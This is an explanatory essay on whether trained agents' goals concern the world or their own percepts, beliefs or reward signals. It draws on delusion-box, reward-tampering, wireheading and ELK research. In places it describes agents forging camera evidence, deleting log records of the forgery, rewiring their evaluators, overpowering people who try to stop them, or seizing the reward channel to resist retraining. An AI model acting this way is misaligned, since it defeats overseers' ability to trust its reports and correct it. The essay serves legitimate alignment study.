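# Changing the world without changing a trained agent's beliefs: experiments on what its goals refer to

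## World state, observation, belief and goal: what the experiments pull apart

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Developers usually obtain its behaviour by training, in which they score what the agent does and an algorithm adjusts it until high-scoring behaviour becomes common. The developers know what they scored, but it is harder to determine what the trained agent is trying to bring about. An agent that reliably keeps a crate in a certain room may have the goal that the crate be there, or the goal that its camera picture, its records or its internal estimate show the crate there. While the estimate is accurate, the two goals call for the same actions.

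Experimenters can try to tell the goals apart by making the agent's estimate differ from the world. They either move the crate without the agent noticing or change the agent's estimate and leave the crate alone, then watch what the agent does. The evidence comes from agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error for a numerical reward), language models that act through tools or text commands, and animals and people.

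Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, accepts that talk of goals and beliefs is a figure of speech when applied to calculators and compilers, but not when applied to AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, Levine notes, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The experiments need only a thin sense of these words. A *belief* is the agent's internal representation of what its environment is like, to the extent that the agent uses that representation to choose its actions. This definition does not require the agent to be aware of anything.

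### The loop between agent and environment

The *world state* is how the environment actually is, whether or not the agent has evidence of it. An *observation* is what reaches the agent's inputs at a given step. In a chess program the two are the same, because the program sees the whole board. In most environments the agent observes only part of the world state, and the usual mathematical model for these is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next world state depends only on the present one and the action.

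Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce the model with a robot finding its way around an office building where some corridors look the same. If the robot mapped each observation straight to an action, it would do the same thing in every place that looked alike. It has to remember where it has been and what it has tried. Their remedy is to split the agent in two. One part, the state estimator, keeps a belief: a probability for each possible world state. The other part, the policy, takes that belief and returns an action. At every step the agent acts, the world state changes, a new observation arrives, and the estimator revises the belief by a single rule:

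b′(s′) ∝ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of world state s, and T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a turns s into s′. O(s′, a, o) is the chance of receiving observation o once the world is in s′. The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The agent first predicts the effect of its action, then reweights the prediction by how well each possible state fits what it now observes.

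An example from the same paper illustrates the rule. Four cells stand in a row, the third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A robot that is equally likely to be in any of those three tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. It does not see the goal, so its belief becomes 10% for the first cell, 45% for the second and 45% for the fourth. After it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, its belief in the fourth cell rises to 74%, so it has learned a good deal about its position from two identical observations.

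In this set-up, the policy receives the belief and never the world state, so a change in the world can affect the agent's choices only after it affects the belief. The model also does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information. For example, driving to a room to look inside uses time and energy, and it also lets the robot observe what is there.

Trained agents seldom have an identifiable state estimator. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement for language-model agents, in which the system appends every action and observation to a growing text and the model infers the situation afresh each time it acts. Such an agent can still carry a lot of information about its environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives an algorithm that recovers a predictive model of the environment from the policy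 of any agent that meets a wide range of goals with bounded error, though the guarantee becomes trivial for an agent that can handle only goals one step deep. This result concerns how the environment responds to actions and does not show that the agent represents where a particular object is now, so an experimenter who wants to make claims about that belief has to measure it.

### A courier, a crate and two candidate goals

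Suppose a courier robot works in a building with several rooms. Its trainers reward it for every time step that a certain crate is in room G. People and other robots sometimes push the crate out, and the courier's job is to bring it back. The courier can check room G through a camera that sends it pictures or by driving there.

After long training, the courier does this well. One hypothesis is that it has a *world-directed goal*, "the crate is in G". Whether this goal is met depends on the world state, whatever the courier believes. The rival hypothesis is that it has a *representation-directed goal*, "I represent the crate as in G". This goal is met or missed by the courier's representation, which could be an observation (the camera picture), the belief, or an internal signal such as a running estimate of how well things are going.

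Both couriers act on their representations, not only the second. Even a courier that wants the crate itself in G has only its belief to go by when it decides whether to set off. The hypotheses differ over what would count as success.

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat goals as representations that combine with knowledge of the world to produce behaviour. If a rat has been finding water at one spot in a maze and changes its route with little new training once the water has moved, that is evidence that it has a goal as well as a habit. Because behaviour depends on both goals and knowledge, it is hard to tell from behaviour what a goal refers to. Abel and Ho observe that when an agent only ever receives a stream of observations, its wants have to show up in how it steers what it observes. Both couriers steer towards pictures of a crate in G, though for one of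 them the pictures may be a by-product.

Ordinary training rewards the two goals equally on average. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a push into G succeeds 90% of the time and the camera is right 95% of the time. After pushing the crate but before looking, the courier gives a probability of 0.9 to the crate being in G. A picture with the crate in it raises that belief to about 0.99, and a picture of an empty room lowers it to about 0.32. The courier sees the crate in 86% of runs and an empty room in 14%, so its average belief after looking is 0.9, which is also the share of runs in which the crate really is in G. Rewarding the crate's position would therefore give the same average reward as rewarding the courier's confidence.

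In 4.5% of single runs, the crate is in G while the picture shows an empty room. But the courier cannot distinguish these runs from ones in which the push failed, so its best next move is the same under both goals, probably to go and look.

Kaelbling and colleagues encountered this equivalence when they rewrote a POMDP as a problem about beliefs. The reward for holding belief b becomes Σₛ b(s)R(s), the average of the ordinary reward R weighted by how likely the agent thinks each state is. They concede that the agent then "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". They answer that the state estimator uses a correct model of the world, so the believed probabilities are the true ones and the reward for a belief is the true expected reward.

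The answer is sound, and it rests entirely on the correctness of the model. If the camera is honest throughout training, nobody interferes with the courier's memory, and the courier has no means of interfering with either, then the only way to raise its belief that the crate is in G is to put the crate in G. Couriers with either goal push the crate, double-check doubtful pictures and collect the same reward. The training algorithm works from behaviour and reward, so it has nothing with which to favour one over the other. (Whether the two goals could rank every possible plan alike, outside training as well, is a stronger claim and needs its own argument.)

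### Changing the world, the belief, or both

The obvious remedy is to break the condition on purpose. An experimenter can change the world state, the belief, both or neither, which gives four cases. Each begins with the crate in G and the courier believing it is there.

| | Belief left as it was | Belief changed |
|---|---|---|
| **World left as it was** | The crate is in G and the courier represents it in G. This satisfies both goals. | The crate is in G and the courier represents it in room H. This satisfies only the world-directed goal. |
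| **World changed** | The crate is in H and the courier represents it in G. This satisfies only the representation-directed goal. | The crate is in H and the courier represents it in H. This satisfies neither goal. |

The undisturbed case provides the baseline for how often the courier checks the camera, how often it visits, and how it spends its time.

In a *hidden change*, the crate moves but the courier's belief about where it is stays the same. For example, someone wheels the crate to room H while the courier is charging at the far end of the building, and the camera keeps sending an old picture. In a *belief edit*, the experimenter leaves the crate where it is and overwrites the courier's stored record, or alters the activity inside its network, so that the courier represents the crate as being in H.

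When the courier watches somebody take the crate to H, the world and the courier's belief change together. The experiment needs this condition to show what the courier does when it correctly registers a loss. Without that comparison, a failure to fetch the crate after a hidden change could mean only that the courier is bad at fetching crates.

The table shows whether each goal is satisfied, but the courier's immediate behaviour follows its belief under either goal. After a hidden change, both kinds of courier carry on as before because they believe that the crate is in G. After a belief edit, both drive to H for a crate that is not there. So an observer would be wrong to conclude from the courier's inaction after a hidden change that it did not care about the crate. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes the same point about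 language models moving through grid worlds, where an agent can fail to reach the goal and still act sensibly given its imperfect picture of the grid. The researchers therefore decoded that picture from GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations and judged the model's moves against it.

The table assumes that the representation in question is the courier's belief. If the goal concerns the camera picture instead, overwriting the stored record leaves that goal satisfied, because the picture still shows the crate. The table also assumes that each intervention had its intended effect and no others. A flicker in the camera feed might alert the courier to the manipulation, and a clumsy edit might damage its ability to plan. Experimenters have to rule out such side effects with a *manipulation check*, a separate measurement of what changed and what stayed the same.

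### While the change is hidden, at disclosure, and when there is a choice

Because the agent's first response follows its belief under either goal, the same behaviour means quite different things at different times in the experiment.

While the change is hidden, the courier has no evidence that its belief no longer matches the world. It may make a routine visit to G, and the rate of such visits is worth recording, but if it stays at its charger, we learn almost nothing about its goal.

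*Disclosure* is the moment when the agent gets evidence of the mismatch, as when the courier opens the door of room G and finds the floor bare. A courier with the world-directed goal learns that it began failing some time ago, while one with the representation-directed goal begins failing only now, when its belief changes. Both have a reason to go and find the crate.

An agent can receive evidence without updating its beliefs. Wang and colleagues studied language-model agents doing household tasks in a text environment, where an agent could be told that a knife lay on the table and go on searching for a knife. They collected 100 such cases and asked the agent yes-or-no questions before it acted, after it acted, and again after the observation. The agents were close to neutral before acting. After acting, they held a strong but wrong belief about the result, which the observation shifted only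 slightly and did not correct. The researchers call this *belief inertia*. When they added a true description of the situation to the agent's text, the measured beliefs became correct and the agents succeeded more often. The researchers chose these cases because the agents had ignored something, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often this happens. It does show that a courier that does nothing after disclosure may still not believe what it was told, so the experimenter has to measure its belief again before concluding that it is indifferent.

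The experimenter then gives the informed courier options that affect the world and the courier's belief differently. It can haul the crate back from H, or it can take a *tampering option*, an action that changes its evidence or its belief without changing the world state that they are about. For example, it could hang a photograph of the full room in front of the camera.

The choice of tampering option to offer an agent depends on which representation its goal might concern. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a grid world in which an agent earns reward for each diamond that appears in its camera view of a goal area. Certain tiles add a fake diamond to the view. If the reward depends only on the latest observation, the agent does best by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area. This tampering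 can fail if the reward depends on the agent's belief instead, because an agent with a good memory and an accurate model of its camera can keep track of where the real diamonds are.

By the same reasoning, a courier whose goal concerned its own belief might turn down the photograph, since it would remember hanging it. Experimenters who offered only photographs would then mistake this courier for one that wanted the crate. Offering to rewrite the courier's memory would be a better test, but still imperfect, because Everitt and colleagues also describe belief-based agents that judge the future by their present way of forming beliefs. Such agents gain nothing from corrupting how they form beliefs.

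### Why false evidence of success matters

False evidence could fully satisfy an agent with a representation-directed goal. Everitt and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination. The car then stops driving, which is a success by the standard it is using.

The worry grows with the agent's ability to plan. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine a system that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions work by tampering with the cameras. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to that work, illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault. An overseer needs to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction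 that somebody will make it look as if it stayed. This is difficult because the overseer watches through the same cameras, and a good forgery produces the same footage as success.

False evidence is also a hazard for world-directed agents, but in a different way. In Levine's example, a delivery drone with a harmless goal sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the destination. If the drone wants the pizza to reach the customer, a corrected map gives it a reason to go back. But if it wants its own log to read "delivered", the corrected map works against that goal, and a drone that can plan ahead would have some reason to keep the old one. Better maps and cameras may be enough to fix the first drone, while the second would need a different goal. Its developers could not tell from a record of accurate deliveries which of the two they had built.

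## The view that a trained agent's goal is about its own percepts or internal signals

Some theorists think that every purposeful system has a goal about the signals that reach it, because it can compare its goal only with those signals. On this view, a delivery drone's goal would be something like having its log read "delivered". William Powers, who brought the mathematics of engineering control systems into psychology, built a general account of human and animal behaviour on this idea. He and two colleagues published the basic principles in 1960, and the account is now known as perceptual control theory.

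### Powers and the control of perception

The theory treats a living thing as something like a car's cruise control. The driver picks a speed, and a sensor reports the actual speed from the spin of the drive shaft. A comparator subtracts the reported speed from the chosen speed, and the difference, called the error, sets the throttle. On a hill the reported speed falls, the error grows, and the throttle opens until the error is almost gone. The device has no sensor for hills or wind and reacts only to the reported speed.

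Powers held that animals and people vary their behaviour to control their perceptions. He used "perception" to mean a signal inside the organism that stands for something outside it. The reference value, the level at which the organism holds that signal, also comes from inside the organism.

A common example is a person using a mouse to keep a cursor level with a moving target. Leaving out a short delay in perception, the model has three lines:

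p = C − T

e = r − p

C_new = C_old + G · e · dt

C and T are the heights of the cursor and the target, p is the perceived gap between them, and r is the gap the person is trying to keep, here zero. The error e times the reaction strength G sets how fast the cursor moves during a short time dt. In simulations, these steps reproduce a person's cursor movements to within about 4% of their range. The target affects the cursor only through p. If a distorted screen added two centimetres to p, the cursor would settle two centimetres below the target and e would be zero.

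An observer can't usually see the reference value, so Powers devised a test to find out what a system is controlling. For the courier robot and its crate, the experimenter guesses at a variable, such as the crate's distance from the middle of room G, and works out how a slow, gentle push would change it if the courier did nothing. The push has to be gentle because the experimenter would learn nothing about what the courier was controlling by overpowering it. If the crate ends up where the push alone would have taken it, the guess was wrong. If the courier's movements cancel the push, the guess may be right, and the experimenter then covers the camera and locks the door so that the courier can't sense the crate. The courier should now stop cancelling the push. If it doesn't, it must be controlling some other variable that usually moves with the crate. The experimenter repeats the test with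 similar guesses, such as the crate's distance from the door.

The test separates variables of that sort well, but it is less good at separating a goal about the crate from a goal about the picture of the crate. Covering the camera stops a courier with either goal, since both need evidence before they can act. A more useful disturbance would be to turn the camera a few degrees, so that a well-placed crate seems to have slid towards the door. A courier whose goal is about the picture will push the crate out of place to correct the picture. A courier whose goal is to keep the crate itself in the middle will do the same unless it knows that the camera has moved.

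A cruise control has no representation of its own sensor, so it could never discount a false reading, and Powers's description of it seems correct. But it also never looks for ways to feed its sensor a false speed. The theory describes what such a system holds steady, but to predict deliberate tampering, we must also assume that the system plans.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes planning agents that are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer could run. Each agent considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far and takes the action with the highest expected future utility. Utility here is a score computed from the agent's history of actions and observations.

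Ring and Orseau placed a *delusion box* between the agent and its surroundings. The box is a function d that can change observations before the agent receives them, so if the surroundings produce oᵉ, the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box initially leaves observations unchanged. They then asked which of four agents would reprogram it.

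A reward-seeking agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of each observation, so it can program the box to show a constant 1. Suppose it gives probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r̄ without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P · r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay full reward. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

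P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The threshold is two thirds for an agent that earns 0.5 per step honestly. It rises to about 91% for an agent that earns 0.9, because that agent has less to gain.

The goal-seeking agent gets a single reward when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the reward halves with each step of delay. It will use the box if P exceeds 2 to the power of (forged steps − honest steps). For example, if it needs ten steps to fetch the crate and three to forge a convincing sequence of pictures, it will use the box if P is above 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, programs the box to produce predictable observations.

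The exception is the knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility rises as it rules out possible environments. The box returns only what the agent has programmed it to return, so the agent learns nothing from it about the complicated world behind it. Ring and Orseau argue that an optimal agent of this kind will not use the box consistently, which still allows occasional use. They describe the other agents as "not inherently interested in the environment, but only in some inner value".

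Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" backed by "arguments", rather than "theorems" with "proofs". Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, agrees that the arguments are not complete proofs, though they are written formally. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this family, illustrates the reward-seeking case with a grid world. One tile lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest number the program can handle, around 10¹⁶, which is far more than it can earn without using the tile.

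Ring and Orseau's definition of utility limits these results more. Even their goal-seeking agent has a goal "based on the observations only", so forged observations satisfy it by definition. Their arguments show what a capable planner does if its goal is about what it observes, but give no reason to think that a trained agent has such a goal. Hibbard responded by defining utility on a learned model of the world instead.

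### Why a learner might settle on the signal

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne try to close that gap. Their agent must infer from its rewards what it is supposed to bring about.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the idea with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1. The number always accurately measures how good the world is, so the designers can't have chosen the wrong thing to measure. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

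The agent can explain its rewards in two ways. On the distal explanation, the reward is the number on the box. On the proximal one, it is the number that the camera picks up. Evidence can shift the odds between them only if they predict it differently:

P(prox | history) / P(dist | history) = [P(history | prox) / P(history | dist)] × [P(prox) / P(dist)]

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the two explanations predict the same rewards, so the ratio in the first bracket is 1 and even a million rewards leave the odds unchanged.

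The agent could look for a difference by holding a card with "1" written on it in front of the camera. It will then receive a reward of 1, as the proximal explanation predicts. Cohen and colleagues argue the agent may conclude that what satisfied its makers "was the sending of the reward itself; no observation can refute that".

That is right, but it cuts both ways. An agent that took its rewards to be reports about the box could decide that the card had spoiled the report, and no observation would refute that either. So a lot depends on how the agent weighs the two explanations before it tests them, and this is among the assumptions that Cohen and colleagues spell out. Four of them give the agent its motive:

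- It is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how an unfamiliar environment works, including where its reward comes from.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands what learning costs and what it is worth.
- It has no large built-in bias towards the distal explanation.
- It can test the two explanations against each other cheaply.

Two further assumptions are about whether the agent would succeed. One is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. The other is that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat weaker opponents, including people who try to stop it, whenever it can win.

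Some invented numbers illustrate how the four work together. Suppose the agent gives the proximal explanation a 1% chance, gets 0.8 per step honestly, and would get 1 per step if the card worked. By trying the card, it risks losing at most one step's reward, 0.8, for a 1% chance of gaining 0.2 on every later step, which averages 0.002 per step. With more than 400 steps to go, the expected gain exceeds the possible loss. If the agent gave the proximal explanation one chance in a million, it would need more than four million steps. An agent that planned only a few steps ahead would never try the card.

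The assumption about bias seems the most open to doubt, and Cohen concedes that it fails for some agents. If an agent has only ever seen chess boards, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records who won. He expects this advantage in simplicity to shrink for agents that do useful work in the physical world, since they need a detailed model of that world anyway. That seems plausible for a system that runs a business, but it is less clear for the courier, which has only operated in one building.

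### What each kind of agent would tamper with

"My goal is about something on my side" can mean several things, and they lead to different kinds of tampering.

If the courier's goal is about its observations, a false screen is enough to satisfy it, even though the courier knows the screen is false. An experimenter who measured its belief would find that it correctly places the crate in room H, yet it stays in front of a picture of room G. Ring and Orseau point out a drawback for their goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, which have to overwrite what the world sends them and so can no longer observe the world. Their reward-seeking agent can alter the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it can keep watching for threats. In a simplified case where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, they argue that its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent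 whose only aim is to survive.

If the goal is about current belief, the agent must also forget that it hung the screen. Idealised agents such as AIXI can't do this, because they keep a perfect record of their history. But Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, point out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can modify that memory. A language-model agent whose memory is a running log would have to forge the evidence and then delete the log entries that record the forgery.

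Such an agent may also be able to meet its goal with less effort by not looking. Suppose the courier's goal is met whenever it thinks the crate is more likely than not to be in G. With the success rates used earlier, it meets that standard after a single push, and a picture of an empty room would lower its confidence below one half. A courier that wanted the crate in G would check if checking took little effort, because it could then push again if the room was empty. The courier with the all-or-nothing belief goal does better not to use the camera, at least until its confidence has faded on its own.

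The third possibility is a goal about an internal signal, such as a running total of reward or a level that stands for a need. An agent can satisfy such a goal without a false picture or a false belief. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) recalls experiments in which rats could choose between food and electrical stimulation of the reward centres in their brains, and chose the stimulation to the point of starvation. The rats didn't need to think they had eaten. AI researchers took the term *wireheading* from the wire in the rat's brain. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) uses the term only for interfering with the measurement of reward, not for exploiting a badly designed one. Trained agents can do something similar. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents relieved an artificial need and left their task undone.

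What the agent has reason to do also depends on whether the signal accumulates. Suppose the courier's camera shows a stale picture for fifty steps and its internal counter adds a point for each. If its goal is a high total, it loses nothing when it discovers the mistake, because it keeps the points, and it would have a reason to protect the counter from a reset. A signal that fades, as fullness does after a meal, gives the agent a reason to keep seeking whatever restores it.

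### Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Much of this assumes that an agent trained on reward ends up pursuing reward. When they introduce Cohen, the hosts of Hear This Idea raise the main objection, that models may not automatically pursue it. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope are best known for this objection. In their account, the training algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computation came before it, and the agent may never receive the number as an input or have any concept of it. Training that rewards a courier when a crate is in G could leave it with a goal about crates, or about tidy rooms.

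An agent could understand reward and still turn it down. Critics of Cohen's argument give the example of a monk who can predict that narcotics would feel better than any meditation, but refuses them because he knows they would change what he wants.

Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without aiming at reward. To do well, an agent that gets fifty plays at each of a series of unfamiliar video games must work out what produces reward in each one, test its guesses, and do whatever works. Cohen counts that as deliberately optimising reward, whatever the agent's deeper motive, and he expects an agent that finds the strategy effective there to try it elsewhere. He also rejects the comparison with people, who mostly don't spend their lives chasing pleasure signals, because people are born with many drives that they didn't learn from reward. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence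 about a system whose goals all come from reinforcement.

The reply is convincing for agents that receive rewards as they work and have to adapt to them, but much less so for a courier that does one job and stopped learning when training ended. Cohen accepts that an agent can collect reward at chess just by trying to win, and an agent that has stopped learning cannot run the experiment with the card and learn from the result.

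Pope points out that tampering doesn't necessarily reveal an agent's goal, because an agent that cared only about crates might still seize control of its reward channel to prevent further training from changing its goal. But the tampering should differ with the motive. An agent that wants reward has a reason to set the signal as high as possible, whereas one protecting its goal only needs to stop the signal from changing that goal.

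Powers's version of the view doesn't depend on reward, so it could still be true even if Turner and Pope are right about reward. A courier with no interest in its reward could still have learned to keep a picture of a crate in front of it, because throughout its training the picture was present exactly when the crate was.

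## The view that a trained agent's goal is about the world

Powers located every goal inside the agent because a system can compare its goal only with the signals it receives. The opposing view accepts this limit on comparison but denies that the goal must therefore be inside the agent. A doctor treating a fever has only the thermometer to go by, but she wouldn't count it as a cure if the patient dipped the thermometer in cold water. She wants the patient to be healthy and uses the reading to judge whether she has succeeded.

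The same distinction applies to a robot that plans. Before acting, the courier predicts where each plan would lead. If its goal is world-directed, it scores a plan by how likely the crate is to be in room G afterwards, whereas if its goal is representation-directed, it scores the plan by how likely its camera picture or its own record is to show the crate there. The courier computes both scores from its model, so we cannot infer which goal it has from its reliance on a representation. Its own record is no easier to aim at than the crate, because the record is a pattern in a memory chip, and the courier can plan to change that pattern only if its model includes the chip.

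This reply shows that a goal about the world is possible, but more argument is needed to show that an agent could be built with one and that training might produce one.

### Scoring the modelled world

Hibbard designed agents of this kind in answer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box, the device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. His agent learns a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the state of the modelled environment:

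u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and z is one possible course of events inside that model. The agent scores each course of events and weights the score by how probable that course is. The history has to include actions because a picture of a crate in G is not evidence that a crate is there if the courier has just hung a photograph in front of the camera, though it is good evidence if the courier has left the camera alone.

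Hibbard gives the everyday example of his dogs. He can't see or hear them, but he is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he infers from his model that they are reasonably happy. Because he cares how they are, he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him false beliefs about them.

Suppose again that the courier's push works 90% of the time and its camera is right 95% of the time, the invented numbers used earlier. After pushing the crate, the courier compares two plans. It can look through the camera and push again if the room seems empty, or it can cover the camera with a photograph of the crate in G. Assume that a second push never dislodges a crate already there, and that the camera's errors are independent.

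| Plan | Chance that the crate is in G afterwards | Chance that the camera then shows it there |
|---|---|---|
| Look, and try again if the room seems empty | 98.6% | 94% |
| Hang the photograph | 90% | 100% |

A courier that scores the crate in its model chooses to look. Its model predicts that the photograph will change the picture, leave the crate where it is, and hide a failed push that the courier could have corrected. The courier can reject the photograph without trying it because that plan's predicted score is lower.

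Hibbard works through two small artificial environments. In one, the agent can directly observe a switch that takes a random value every fourth step and holds it in between. The agent scores a point whenever its action matches the switch's next value. An agent that watches the switch is always right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. An agent that uses the delusion box to overwrite its view can only guess, and averages 0.5.

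Hibbard acknowledges that these are examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. They also reward the agent for watching in a way that the courier's job does not. The agent can't influence the switch, so it scores only by knowing the switch's position. The crate counts as being in G whether or not the courier knows, so the courier gains from looking only when it could act on what it sees.

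Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the contrast with reward-seeking agents into two formulas. B stands for the agent's beliefs, a for an action, s for the resulting world state and r for the reward the agent receives:

V_reward(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · r

V_utility(a) = Σ B(s | a) · u(s)

The received reward does not appear in the second formula, so the agent gains nothing by inflating it. Both formulas use the agent's beliefs, but only the first treats evidence as the thing to maximise. A drawback, as Everitt and Hutter point out, is that somebody has to write u in terms of the agent's internal representation of the world, which is very hard when that representation is a neural network its designers can't read.

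The design also depends on the model being accurate. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting himself while drying his hair. He considers this a much simpler failure than wireheading, and it is, because only his belief was wrong, not his goal. An experimenter who sees only the result could easily confuse the two failures.

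### Tampering with the evaluator

An agent could tamper with the part of itself that does the scoring, as well as with its evidence. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) argues that reinforcement learning can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and instead proposes agents that learn and pursue a utility function they don't know at first. It also describes a simpler design, the *observation-utility agent*, which has a fixed utility function.

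Abram Demski, who works on the theory of AI alignment, explains observation-utility agents by imagining the scoring program in a box. A reward-maximising agent predicts what number the box will give out, while an observation-utility agent feeds the futures it imagines into the box as it is now.

Suppose the courier's box gives 1 when the crate is in G and 0 otherwise, and the courier considers leaving the crate in H and rewiring the box to always give 10. The plan scores 10 if the courier predicts the box's future output, but 0 if it uses the present box to judge that future. In a related result, Hibbard proves that an agent able to rewrite itself will never change its utility function if it changes itself only for a strict gain and the environment can neither read nor alter its program.

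The observation-utility design alone does not protect against the photograph. If the box scores camera pictures, even the present, unaltered box will give the highest score to an imagined picture of the crate in G. A courier needs both Hibbard's model, to reject the photograph, and Dewey's present evaluator, to reject the rewiring.

Demski argues that this solves only the *easy problem of wireheading*, in which the designers already have the right evaluator and need only connect it properly. The *hard problem* arises when nobody can write the evaluator down. For instance, an agent that is supposed to satisfy a person might manipulate the person into being easy to satisfy. Demski makes the same distinction for the delusion box. An agent will avoid the box if its model represents it as a source of false observations, but no model is perfect, and the agent will fail to recognize some deceptions.

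Letting the agent learn its evaluator from evidence can bring the original difficulty back. Everitt and Hutter note that such an agent may want to alter the evidence so that it supports a utility function that is easier to satisfy. They propose allowing an action only if two predictions of the reward agree, one from the agent's model of the world and one from its beliefs about what is valuable. For example, a chess agent may be certain that its sensor, once rewired, will report a win, but not know whether the position on the board is a win. Its two predictions then disagree, so the rule forbids the rewiring. How to give the agent suitable starting beliefs about value remains an open question.

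### What reinforcement tends to strengthen

Hibbard and Dewey assume a designer who chooses how the agent evaluates its plans. Nobody makes that choice in training, so the world-directed view also needs a reason to expect training to produce goals about crates. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* offers one, based on the point that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. While the courier is earning its rewards, those computations mostly deal with crates, doors and routes. If it later discovers its reward counter, it will use the goals it already has to judge whether to set the counter to maximum. It may also foresee that the resulting reward would train it to set counters and neglect crates, which is a further reason to leave the counter alone.

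Turner restricts the argument to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behaviour directly and have no built-in planning with a learned model. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes makes a parallel case for agents that do plan with such a model. He separates the planner, which has desires, from a simple updating rule that edits them. When the reward differs from what the agent predicted, the rule adjusts the desirability of whatever the agent has in mind at that moment.

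Two features of this rule work against a desire for reward itself. Credit may go mainly to thoughts that slightly precede the unexpected reward, and the reward signal comes too late for that. The rule also stops changing the agent's desires once the agent predicts its rewards well. For example, a child learns early that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Years later she learns that some signals in her brain predict it equally well, but by then no prediction error remains to make those signals desirable. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers". He still expects some desire for reward to develop alongside other desires, but doubts that it will displace them.

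*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do aim at reward. Turner has since conceded that language models are a harder case than he had assumed. These models are trained on text about reward before their reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward are already there for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

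The argument also has a gap that matters more for the courier. The timing of credit is evidence against the reward signal being the goal, but in training a picture of the crate in G came before the reward as reliably as the crate itself did. Finders Keepers then favours whichever concept the courier formed earlier. Byrnes allows that learners may be biased towards simple functions of their sensory input, so the courier could have learned a pattern of pixels before it formed any concept of a crate.

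The credit would shift if the courier had experience in which the picture didn't match the crate's real position. For example, if the camera sometimes froze during training while the trainers kept basing reward on where the crate really was, a concept that allowed for camera faults would predict reward better than the picture alone. Without such experience, Turner and Byrnes give good reason to doubt that the courier's goal is reward, but much less reason to think that its goal is about the crate rather than the picture.

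### What the agent's "crate" corresponds to

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* raises a difficulty for any claim that a goal is about the world. He models a person as an agent whose values depend on *latent variables*, the things in its model that it infers rather than observes. For example, a person observes the light reaching the eye but infers trees, cars and other people's happiness. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and never find out. The hope is about the friend, not the hoper's estimate of how the friend is doing. But the variable "my friend's happiness" is part of the hoper's model, and something has to connect it to the actual friend.

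Some variables in an agent's model may correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would satisfy the wish. Wentworth is more hopeful about "tree", since trees share a pattern that even an alien with a very different model could recognise and use to make predictions. Hibbard's design has a similar problem, because the designer specifies something like "John Smith is healthy" before the agent has learned its model, and the learned model may contain nothing that matches the specification.

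Suppose that the crate carried a yellow label throughout training. An engineer would name one variable in the courier's model "the crate is in G", but that variable might really track the label. Someone peels off the label, sticks it to the wall of room G and wheels the crate away, and the courier stays at its charger. The courier's goal may still be entirely about the world, even though it seems content with false evidence, because the label really is in G. If a courier with that goal had moved the label itself, an experimenter would have recorded tampering, even though the courier had achieved its goal.

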